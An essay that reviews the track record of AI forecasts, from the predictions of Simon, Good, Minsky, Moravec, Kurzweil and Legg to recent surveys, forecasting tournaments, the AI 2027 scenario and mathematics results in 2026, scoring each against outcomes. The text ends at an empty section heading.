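In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, said that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosive development of science in 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent" machine in about 1994, give or take ten years, which was 16 years later than his first date. Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

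People often cite such statements as a reason to discount today's forecasts. To see whether they should, Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down the originals and read them in context. He found that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that later writers commonly exaggerate it.

His clearest example is a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, in which the journalist Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied saying this and wrote a long rebuttal. Darrach also claimed that a Stanford robot could explore the moon for months without instructions, though the robot could barely get down a straight corridor, and he misnamed Alan Turing "Ronald".

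Muehlhauser's defence of Simon is weaker. Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser doubts that this meant human-level AI, because Simon expected people to keep an advantage in jobs such as driving earth-movers and serving customers face to face. But Simon meant comparative advantage, the economic idea that people keep the jobs where machines outdo them by the least, even if machines can do every job. He distinguished what machines would be able to do from what it would be profitable to have them do, and his forecast of what they would be able to do was wrong.

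The most outspoken forecasters weren't typical. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, 27% expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later. Most respondents expected it by 2022, which was too early on most definitions, but they were far more cautious than Good. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out that the survey had about ten times as many respondents as there are recorded public predictions from before 1980.

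After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The AI boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that copied specialists' decisions in one narrow area. The search behind Muehlhauser's collection found only three individual forecasts of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992. So the claim that AI researchers have always promised human-level machines within a few years is based mainly on the forecasts of one small group in one period.

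The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, both judged early AI methods well, but neither gave a timeline that can be scored. Dreyfus argued in 1965 that the methods then in use would not lead to general intelligence, and Muehlhauser thinks he was largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. Shannon suggested in 1961 that tasks such as pattern recognition and translation might need a different type of computer, in which no single component has an easily described function, which fairly describes the neural networks that now do both. In 1963 he expected nothing spectacular from simulated nerve nets for a decade or two, but he did not say when success would come.

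### Ninety-five predictions

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known attempt to study the whole record. It draws on 257 predictions about AI that two researchers at the Singularity Institute, a group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, had collected from the literature since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking the midpoint when the author gave a range.

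Assigning dates to the predictions took some guesswork. According to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the method can date "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" fifty years apart, though the speakers probably meant much the same thing. The data also include Armstrong's own prediction of 2207, though he wrote in *AI timeline prediction data* that he no longer stood by it.

Armstrong and Sotala found that the predictions disagreed widely, with gaps of fifty years common, and that they clustered 16 to 25 years after the date of writing. That range included 21 of 62 expert predictions and 13 of 33 non-expert ones. Experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts and like the 15 that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala had expected poor results, because experts tend to judge well when they repeat a task and quickly learn whether they were right, and nobody forecasting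 human-level AI can do either.

The comparison of experts with non-experts turned out to rest on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the public spreadsheet had no column for expertise. The column that the two men had apparently used recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, as opposed to a model or an argument. Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and Good therefore appeared on both sides, while Darrach, the journalist from *Life*, counted as an expert. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made an error, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again by the kind of person who made them:

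| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ, although the numbers in each are small. The difference doesn't show that the AGI researchers know more, because people who think AGI is near are more likely to choose to work on it. In *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015), AI Impacts guesses that this selection makes such groups' median predicted date around two decades earlier.

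The comparison with failed predictions has a different weakness. Nobody had built human-level AI by 2012, so every prediction that had come due by then was bound to have failed. Predictions of later dates, such as 2030 or 2100, could not yet be judged right or wrong, so until human-level AI is built, we can identify only the predictions that were too early.

### Who got into the collection

The data also depend on who made their predictions public and who collected them. AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results and doubtful entries, added a few missing ones, and ended up with 65 predictions. Muehlhauser found that 46 of these came from three sources: five from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that the blogger Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. The Singularity Institute had close ties to the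 futurists, and Muehlhauser suspects that collectors with friends in machine learning would have found a rather different set.

People who volunteer a prediction also tend to have something exciting to announce. When AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people, about half the surveys gave later dates and the rest gave roughly the same dates. It estimated that the dates in public statements were around a decade earlier overall.

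Predictions do cluster at about 20 years away, but only modestly, since two-thirds fall outside the cluster. AI Impacts found that people before and after 2000 expected similar waits. Most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, so the wait had little time to shrink, and the similarity doesn't necessarily mean that forecasters ignored the evidence and kept naming a comfortable distance. The six predictions from before 1980 were unusually optimistic. All of them were for waits shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which would have a 1.6% probability if each were equally likely to fall above or below it.

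### The Maes-Garreau law

A more cynical theory is that people predict the technology will arrive just before they die, in time to save them. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, named this the Maes-Garreau law in 2007. The computer scientist Pattie Maes had reportedly listed everyone she could find who had predicted that people would upload their minds to computers, and found that each had predicted it for the year they would turn seventy. According to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, nobody kept her data.

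The law fails for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of them fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the law held strictly, each extra year of age would shorten the predicted wait by about a year, so the correlation between age and predicted wait would be near −1. AI Impacts found a correlation of −0.017. The law may still hold for uploading, which would save a person from death much more directly. But if hope of rescue doesn't shape AI forecasts, that is some evidence against wishful thinking as a major cause of early dates.

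### Moravec's comparison of computers with the brain

All three of the forecasts that Muehlhauser's collection contains for 1971 to 1992 came from extrapolating computing power. Two of them were by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. He gave his fullest reasoning in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998):

1. The retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye, detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second.
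2. A robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes about 100 trillion instructions a second.
4. Computing power per dollar had been doubling every one to two years for decades. If that continued, home computers would reach 100 trillion before 2030.

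Moravec based his forecast on cheap computers because he thought nobody would tie up a $20 million machine to do what a person can do. He attributed the early optimists' failures to a lack of computing power. Research budgets had shrunk as fast as computers got cheaper, so from 1960 to 1990 a typical AI program ran at about one million instructions a second, which by his comparison is less than an insect's brainpower.

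The third step is the least certain, since it assumes that the whole brain works about as efficiently as the retina. Moravec checked his estimate against Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 with about a thirtieth of the brain's estimated computing power. The estimate fits that result if Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brain's capacity to chess, which Moravec called plausible but had not measured.

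His dates moved a good deal over the years. The table combines his published forecasts with his own account in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004).

| When | Power to match a brain (operations a second) | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | About 1984, with an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme |
| Late 1970s | 1 trillion | About 2000, with an effort like that of the nuclear weapons laboratories |
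| 1988 | 10 trillion | Before 2010 in a $10 million supercomputer, by 2030 in a $1,000 computer |
| 1998 | 100 trillion | Before 2030 in a home computer |
| 1999 | 100 trillion | By 2040, a freely moving robot with human intellect |

Moravec's book *Mind Children* gave 2010 as a date for hardware, though people sometimes say he predicted human-level AI for that year and then slipped to 2040. The hardware forecast came true early. By 2004 Virginia Tech had linked 1,100 Macintosh computers into a machine that exceeded 10 trillion operations a second, for about $6 million. Human-level AI did not follow, so having that much computing power in one expensive machine was clearly not sufficient.

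The 2040 date comes from *Rise of the Robots*, where Moravec wrote that a personal computer would have to become a million times more powerful. That takes twenty doublings, or 20 years at the pace of the 1990s, but he cautiously allowed 30 or 40.

### Kurzweil and Legg

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions for 2019 did badly, built on the same trend. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he estimated that a brain performs 20,000 trillion calculations a second, based on 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. He expected a $1,000 computer to match that by about 2020. He allowed roughly another decade for the software, which he thought engineers would get largely by scanning and copying the brain. Armstrong and Sotala quote his resulting forecast that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass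 for a human in conversation.

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, relied less on hardware. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, from December 2009, he wrote that he had been predicting for ten years that roughly human-level AGI would arrive in 2025. He gave a probability distribution for the date, with 2025 as the most likely year, a mean of 2028, and a 90% chance of it falling between 2018 and 2036.

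Legg expected the fastest supercomputer to reach a billion billion operations a second by 2020. He concluded that computing power would soon stop being the obstacle and that the remaining task was to find the right algorithms. Neuroscientists had learned that the brain uses a form of reinforcement learning (learning from reward), so AI designers knew this approach could work. Neuroscientists understood the cortex, the brain's outer layer, much less well. Legg guessed that within ten years machine-learning researchers would have generative models (programs that learn the structure of their data well enough to produce more of it) powerful enough to do what the cortex does.

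In the comments, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that equally well-informed people gave very different dates, so 90% confidence in an 18-year window needed an explanation of why the others were wrong. Legg replied that the few people he knew who followed all the relevant fields had roughly similar estimates, but admitted that this was quite likely a selection effect. Two years later, he gave an interviewer 2018, 2028 and 2050 as the dates for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. His middle date had hardly changed, but he now gave a 10% chance to dates after 2050, whereas his earlier range had given only about 5% to dates after 2036.

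### Where these forecasts stand at the end of 2026

None of the three main dates has arrived, and Moravec's is still 14 years away. His hardware estimate was good, since a graphics card that cost about $1,600 in 2022 does roughly 80 trillion operations a second. But robots are well behind his schedule. He expected person-sized robots with the mental abilities of a lizard to be dusting and taking out the garbage by 2010. He wrote that his assumption would be in trouble if robots with as much computing power as a brain still lacked some skill. Housework is beginning to look like such a skill, unless he underestimated the brain's computing power.

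Kurzweil's forecast that a machine will pass a long, demanding Turing test by 2029, three years from now, looks reasonable, since language models can already pass for human in short text conversations. But his hardware forecast was far too optimistic. A graphics card available in 2022 offered about 1/400 of the computing power per dollar that he had predicted for 2020.

The year Legg thought most likely for AGI has passed, and he doesn't claim that AGI arrived in it. According to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*, he said in September 2026 that it was premature to declare AGI achieved, although executives at Nvidia and OpenAI had recently done so. He still gives a 50% chance by 2028, but for "minimal AGI". The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* describes this as an agent that can handle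 the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Legg expects "full AGI", which would also match exceptional human achievements, three to six years after minimal AGI.

Someone who held Legg's 2009 distribution and learned only that AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025 would have moved the median date from 2028 to about 2030. Legg kept it at 2028, so he must have judged that AI had progressed enough to offset that delay.

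Others disagree about how close AGI is, partly because some definitions of it are more demanding than others. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, requires all human cognitive abilities, including the ability to produce a new theory of physics. Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, accepts that definition and expects no AGI this decade. In October 2026, Hassabis moved his estimate to 2028 or 2029, as Tom's Guide reports in *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). If today's systems qualify as AGI, Legg's forecast of 2025 was almost exactly right, but by Hassabis's definition all three forecasts are still unresolved.

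### Skill or luck

The 65 recorded predictions are spread over more than a century, so a few would fall close to almost any year. The common habit of naming a date 15 to 25 years ahead could also have produced these dates by itself. Someone who followed it in 2005 would have said 2020 to 2030. Kurzweil's date was 30 years ahead when he published it, and Legg's was about 25.

Kurzweil and Legg kept their dates, whereas someone who always thinks AI is 20 years away would have moved the date to 2045 by 2025. Moravec's record is less impressive in this respect, because his expected date for adequate hardware moved from 1984 to 2030 in 24 years. The three forecasts are not separate successes, because they all drew on the same long growth in computing power, and Legg's post discusses Kurzweil's version of that trend.

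A forecaster deserves more credit if the cause they named was the real one. Moravec argued from the 1970s that computing power would set the pace of AI. By his account, the orthodox view in the field was that existing computers were fast enough and only ideas were missing. His was a substantial insight, which Kurzweil shared, and it later grew into the biological anchors model, a much more detailed estimate of the computing needed. Armstrong and Sotala objected that arguments from computing power work only if AI needs no new insights, and that forecasters seldom showed that it needed none. Researchers did need new ideas, which fits Legg's view in 2009 that the main question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms. He also correctly expected more computing power to help in the search.

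These forecasts got some details right and others wrong. In 1998 Moravec described how large computers at a factory would learn from huge sets of examples, and how the results would then be copied to many smaller machines. AI companies now train and distribute their models in much this way. But he expected progress to come through robots that matched a lizard, then a mouse, then a monkey, whereas the big advances came from programs trained to predict text. Kurzweil expected progress to come from copying the brain from scans, which played almost no part in those advances.

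Legg's forecast came closest. Most of the techniques he listed in 2009 are now little used, but powerful generative models appeared in about the decade he allowed. In an interview with Patel, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, he noted that in his 2008 thesis he had treated sequence prediction as a large part of the problem of general intelligence, with search and reward to be added afterwards. Language models have developed in roughly that order.

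Sceptics of the time also made predictions. Moravec reported in 1998 that many long-time AI researchers found a timeline of a few centuries more believable than one of a few decades. According to AI Business' *DeepMind Co-founder* (2024), the prevailing belief when Legg first made his forecast was that AGI was 50 to 100 years away, if it ever came. Surveys from those years gave earlier dates. AI Impacts lists a median of 2040 for a survey at a 2009 AGI conference and 2062 for Kruel's interviews with AI researchers. The table shows how far off each date would be if people eventually agreed that AGI arrived in 2030 or 2045.

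| Forecast | Date | Error if 2030 | Error if 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2029 | 1 year | 16 years |
| Legg, 2009 (mean) | 2028 | 2 years | 17 years |
| Moravec, 1999 | 2040 | 10 years | 5 years |
| AGI conference, 2009 | 2040 | 10 years | 5 years |
| Kruel's AI researchers, 2011–2012 | 2062 | 32 years | 17 years |

If AGI arrives in 2030, Kurzweil and Legg will have been more accurate than nearly everyone else. If it arrives in 2045, Legg will have been no more accurate than the AI researchers he disagreed with, and the date will fall outside his 90% range. The researchers who expected it to take centuries would be far off in either case. John McCarthy, who helped found the field, said in 1977 that it would take between five and 500 years, a range that includes every date in the table.

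## Recent forecasts of AI checked against results

Nobody can give the forecasts of Kurzweil, Legg or Moravec a final score until people agree that AGI has arrived, but forecasters have also made hundreds of smaller predictions about AI since 2016, and many of those can now be checked. Forecasters usually underestimated how well AI would do on tests, and badly so in mathematics. They overestimated how fast robots would improve and how fast governments and the public would react.

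### Thirty-two tasks from 2016

When AI Impacts surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2016, it also asked about 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry and writing Python code. For each task, respondents estimated how many years until there was a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of it being feasible, meaning that a leading laboratory could manage it within a year of trying. Levermore (2023) checked the median answers in February 2023. He scored the forecasts for the first five and a half years and allowed one more year for a laboratory to do the work and publish it.

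Levermore judged that ten tasks had become feasible, while the researchers' answers implied about nine. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.21, against 0.25 for answering 50% every time. To test their sense of pace, Levermore rescored the forecasts after multiplying every predicted wait by 1.5, which gave 0.27, and after dividing every wait by 1.5, which gave 0.29. Smaller shifts also made the score worse, so the researchers' general sense of speed was good.

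The researchers were less good at predicting which tasks would come first. Someone who knew only that ten of the 32 tasks would happen, and gave each a 31% chance, would also have scored about 0.21. The researchers gave eight tasks at least a 50% chance of happening in the period, and four of those didn't happen: laundry, StarCraft, Angry Birds, and mastering Atari games with 20 minutes of practice. Six of the ten tasks that did happen had median predicted dates ten years away, among them writing good Python code and answering open-ended questions. AI had advanced faster than expected in text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics.

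Levermore's method was a little harsh on the researchers. If they gave a task a 10% chance of being feasible after three years and 50% after ten, he counted their forecast as 10% at five and a half years, when they would presumably have given a higher figure. Judging which tasks were feasible was also partly a matter of opinion, and he put the true number at anywhere from seven to 15.

### Metaculus questions from 2019 to 2023

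In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI from Metaculus, with prize money for accuracy. By June 2023, 69 had resolved clearly, and Open Philanthropy (2023) compared the crowd's combined forecasts with the results.

The score depended on how much probability the crowd had put near the true value, and spreading it evenly over the permitted range scored zero. The crowd averaged 0.70 and scored above zero on about 70% of questions. This was weak compared with the average of 2.17 for all Metaculus questions of this kind. Forecasts about two years ahead did no worse than forecasts for the same year.

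Overall, the forecasts leaned neither too fast nor too slow, but only because two errors cancelled out. The crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems, and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. It also slightly overestimated economic measures such as the market value of technology companies, but that error could be due to chance. When the crowd was too optimistic, it was usually far too optimistic. In those cases, the true value fell below the crowd's 10th percentile more often than between its 10th percentile and its median.

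Some of the questions that weren't about tests had little to do with AI, so the results are weak evidence that AI does well on tests but disappoints elsewhere. One was about the combined power of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, most of which run numerical simulations and don't train AI. Paper counts over six months depend heavily on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also came due before or soon after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

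### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments (Forecasting Research Institute, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*). The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics. Of the 172 questions, 38 had resolved by mid-2025.

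Four of these were about well-known tests of AI. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual result, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
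| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Events with a probability of 10% sometimes happen, so one such result would prove little. Four in the same direction are harder to attribute to luck. They aren't independent, though, because the same improvement in language models led to all four. The people with the best forecasting records did worse than the specialists here. They had developed their skill in geopolitics, where assuming that little will change is usually a good start.

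Both groups made the opposite mistake on green technology, overestimating its progress. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines to be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines removed 0.01 million. So these forecasters underestimated software but overestimated industrial plant, which somebody has to finance and build.

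Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical participant didn't beat two rules that need no expertise: predicting no change and extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't occur or quantities that change slowly. The median of everybody's forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation. It probably beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

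### The survey for 2025

Around the end of 2024 the group AI Digest asked people to predict how AI would stand a year later. Most of the 421 who answered already expected fast progress. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

| Measure | At the start | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, 1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
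| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exact. Comparing only the final scores makes the other three look more accurate than they were. On Cybench, the forecasters expected a gain of 27 points, but scores rose by 47. Some had assumed that companies would avoid publishing high cybersecurity scores because these would attract scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, the forecasters expected a gain of about 16 points, but scores rose by only 9.

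The forecasts missed by the most on annualised revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Respondents were among the people most enthusiastic about AI progress, yet they expected about half the actual revenue. The survey's starting point was out of date, and the correct figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents wrote that revenue would double or triple, but it grew about 4.8-fold. Even with the correct starting point, tripling would have given only $19.2 billion.

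The forecasters overestimated how much public concern would grow. They expected the share of Americans who named computers or technological advances as the country's most important problem to rise about fivefold, but it rose by roughly half. Some had thought job losses would make AI a leading worry within the year.

The survey also covered OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its own models were. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, a 65% chance that the autonomy rating would do the same, and a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high. Many respondents doubted that a model could give a beginner meaningful help with such weapons. All three ratings rose. The forecasts' Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. A fourth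 question, about persuasion, couldn't be settled because OpenAI dropped the category. This is a risk whenever the answer depends on a company's own judgement.

### Two scenarios from Daniel Kokotajlo

Some forecasters write a story of the coming years instead of answering separate questions. In August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI and now leads the AI Futures Project, published *What 2026 looks like*, a blog post that described the next five years one by one. His later co-authors credit him with predicting, more than a year before ChatGPT was released, that models would reason in written steps, that the US would restrict exports of AI chips, and that training runs would cost $100 million.

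Kokotajlo got other parts wrong. He thought AI would play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, as well as human experts in 2025, but Meta's program Cicero already ranked in the top tenth of players in an online league in 2022. He also expected AI propaganda and censorship to split the internet into separate ideological territories by 2026, and nothing on that scale has happened.

The post gave no probability for each event, so it can't be given a Brier score, and people mostly know of it because so much of it came true. A longer series of predictions suggests that such forecasts succeed less often than the post alone would imply. The annual State of AI Report (2026) ends with about ten predictions for the following year. Of the 69 made from 2018 to 2025, its writers graded 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong.

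Kokotajlo and four co-authors published a second scenario, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. As Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarises it, AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026, become good enough at coding in 2027 to speed up AI research itself, and reach superintelligence by early 2028. The scenario included numbers for things such as benchmarks, revenue and computing power, so that the group could later compare the pace of events with the pace in the scenario. A pace of 100% would mean that events were on schedule, and 50% that they were moving half as fast.

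*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's first grading, put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. The group averaged by category. Weighting all 15 predictions equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, largely because seven of them were about computing power, where progress was closer to schedule. By August 2026 the group put the pace at roughly 70% to 90%, depending on the choice of measures. It now uses that pace as one input to its own forecast dates.

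The errors were not spread evenly:

- Revenue ran ahead of the scenario, as one of the graders pointed out in a reply on the blog Second Thoughts.
- The authors gave the leading company a lead of three to nine months over its rivals. By early 2026 the top American companies were at most about two months apart.
- By the middle of 2026 the Chinese government was supposed to have merged the country's main AI projects and made computing power a priority for them. The authors found no sign of this.
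- Public attention was their biggest numerical error. They had relied on the share of Americans who name technology as the top problem, and they now wonder whether a different measure would have served better, since AI seems much more prominent to them than that number suggests.

The comparison changed sharply in November 2026, when the evaluation organisation METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this would put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. That speed-up is the most important quantity in the scenario, because everything after the start of 2027 depends on AI speeding up AI research, but it is also among the hardest to measure. METR said it wouldn't be surprised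 by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Lifland and his co-authors wrote quickly and warned that their modelling might contain mistakes. They are also assessing their own scenario, so an outsider's calculation would be useful.

### Ajeya Cotra's ten forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI forecasting who came third in the AI Digest survey, tried a format that is easier to score. In January 2026 she named two tasks in each of five subjects, one that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and one that she gave about a 20% chance. She reviewed all ten forecasts on 13 August in Planned Obsolescence (2026), with help from two AI models.

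| Subject | 80% task | State in August | 20% task | State in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Pokémon, as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Slay the Spire 2, as well as a top player after 50 hours | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | A coherent four-minute film from one paragraph | Nearly done | A ten-minute film of festival standard | Not done |
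| Making games | A passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | An excellent ten-hour text adventure | Not done |
| Mathematics | The hardest problem of the 2026 olympiad | Done | A paper fit for a top journal | Done in spirit |

If her probabilities were right, about five of the ten should happen by the end of December, four from the easier column and one from the harder. About four had happened with more than four months left. Her Brier score would be 0.22 if nothing else on the list happened, and a very good 0.10 if the birthday party and the short film did.

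Cotra concluded that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Progress was well ahead of her forecast in mathematics, a bit ahead in games, and about on track in logistics and video. Her separate forecast for the length of software tasks that AI can complete half the time looked too low by early March. She didn't think this meant she had to raise her probabilities for far more dramatic events by the same proportion, because she had picked tasks that were easy to specify, and AI tends to be better at those.

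She had given the wedding the same 20% chance as the mathematics paper, which makes the two a useful contrast. She thought people would clearly pay for AI that could arrange a wedding alone, but agents' lapses in reliability and judgement were still too serious for a project of that size.

### Mathematics in 2026

Forecasters have made their largest recent errors in mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved one. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve another, or substantially help to solve it, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter at 30% or less.

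Little more than a year later, on 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an internal system had proved that the equations describing the motion of fluids can break down in finite time. The system consisted of 10,000 AI agents directed by the company's mathematicians, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

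On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. He worked with the company's model Claude, which he said far outpaced him near the end. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A day later the two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified that both the statement and the proof were correct. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reproduces their joint declaration, which describes checks with several independent programs.

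LEAP's 60% forecast wasn't bad by the Brier score, since the event happened and the squared gap is only 0.16. But it implied a low chance of the event happening so soon. A 60% chance spread evenly from mid-2025 to the end of 2040 comes to a little under 6% a year, or about 8% by the end of 2026. An expert who expected AI to keep getting better would have given the first year and a half an even lower chance. A forecast for a distant date can therefore turn out right even if the forecaster expected progress to be far slower than it was.

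Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that even after the Navier–Stokes proof, superforecasters gave only a 10% chance that AI or anyone else would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. In October an OpenAI model had proved a weaker version of the hypothesis. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating told Hindustan Times, in *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026), that he had never expected to see even that in his lifetime, and that the later full proof was several orders of magnitude more shocking.

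Only 23% of LEAP's experts expected AI to have saturated FrontierMath by the end of 2030, meaning that scores would be too close to the maximum to distinguish good models. During 2025, the best score in Epoch AI's comparison rose from 24% to 40.7%.

Whether some of these questions count as settled depends on their exact terms. LEAP's question allowed human help, but Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires an AI operating independently and publication in a peer-reviewed journal. Its 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035. The Riemann proof may not meet the independence condition, because Alpöge chose the approach and guided the early work. A question about the prize money would also still be open. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Clay Institute hasn't decided whether to pay, and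 its president said the rules predate AI.

### Dates that came too early

Self-driving cars are the best-known case of the opposite error, predicting progress too early. In 2016 John Zimmer, then president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, wrote that autonomous cars would provide most of Lyft's rides within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk expected Tesla to have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year. In the last quarter of 2024, driverless cars provided 0.27% of ride-hailing trips in the United States. A car that can handle 99% of journeys still needs a driver, and companies spent most of those years working on the rare situations that their cars couldn't yet handle.

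Company leaders have also named early dates for AI in general. In December 2024, Musk called it increasingly likely that AI would exceed the intelligence of any single person by the end of 2025. Eight months after that deadline, Cotra's wedding was still far beyond what AI could do. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in January 2025 that AI would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027, so his forecast has until the end of 2027. OpenAI's Sam Altman expected AGI to arrive during President Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029.

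These men run companies that need investors to believe in rapid progress, and they attach no probabilities to their forecasts, so a missed date does them little harm. Their forecasts still deserve attention. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including mathematics, by 2027. In mathematics at least, that forecast now looks closer to the truth than LEAP's median.

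People without a company to promote have also made predictions that ran ahead of events. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner sketched a scenario in which AI revenue reached an annual rate of about $100 billion by mid-2026. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) judges that revenue was meaningfully behind this under any accounting method, with the most generous figure for March at about $60 billion. Aschenbrenner's best-known prediction, that models will do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, is still unresolved.

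Forecasts of rapid AI progress are sometimes right. In 2025 Nate Silver predicted that AI would need 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen predicted one or two, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*. By July 2026 AI had matched superforecasters on the institute's set of questions. In September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants, for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

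### Errors by type of question

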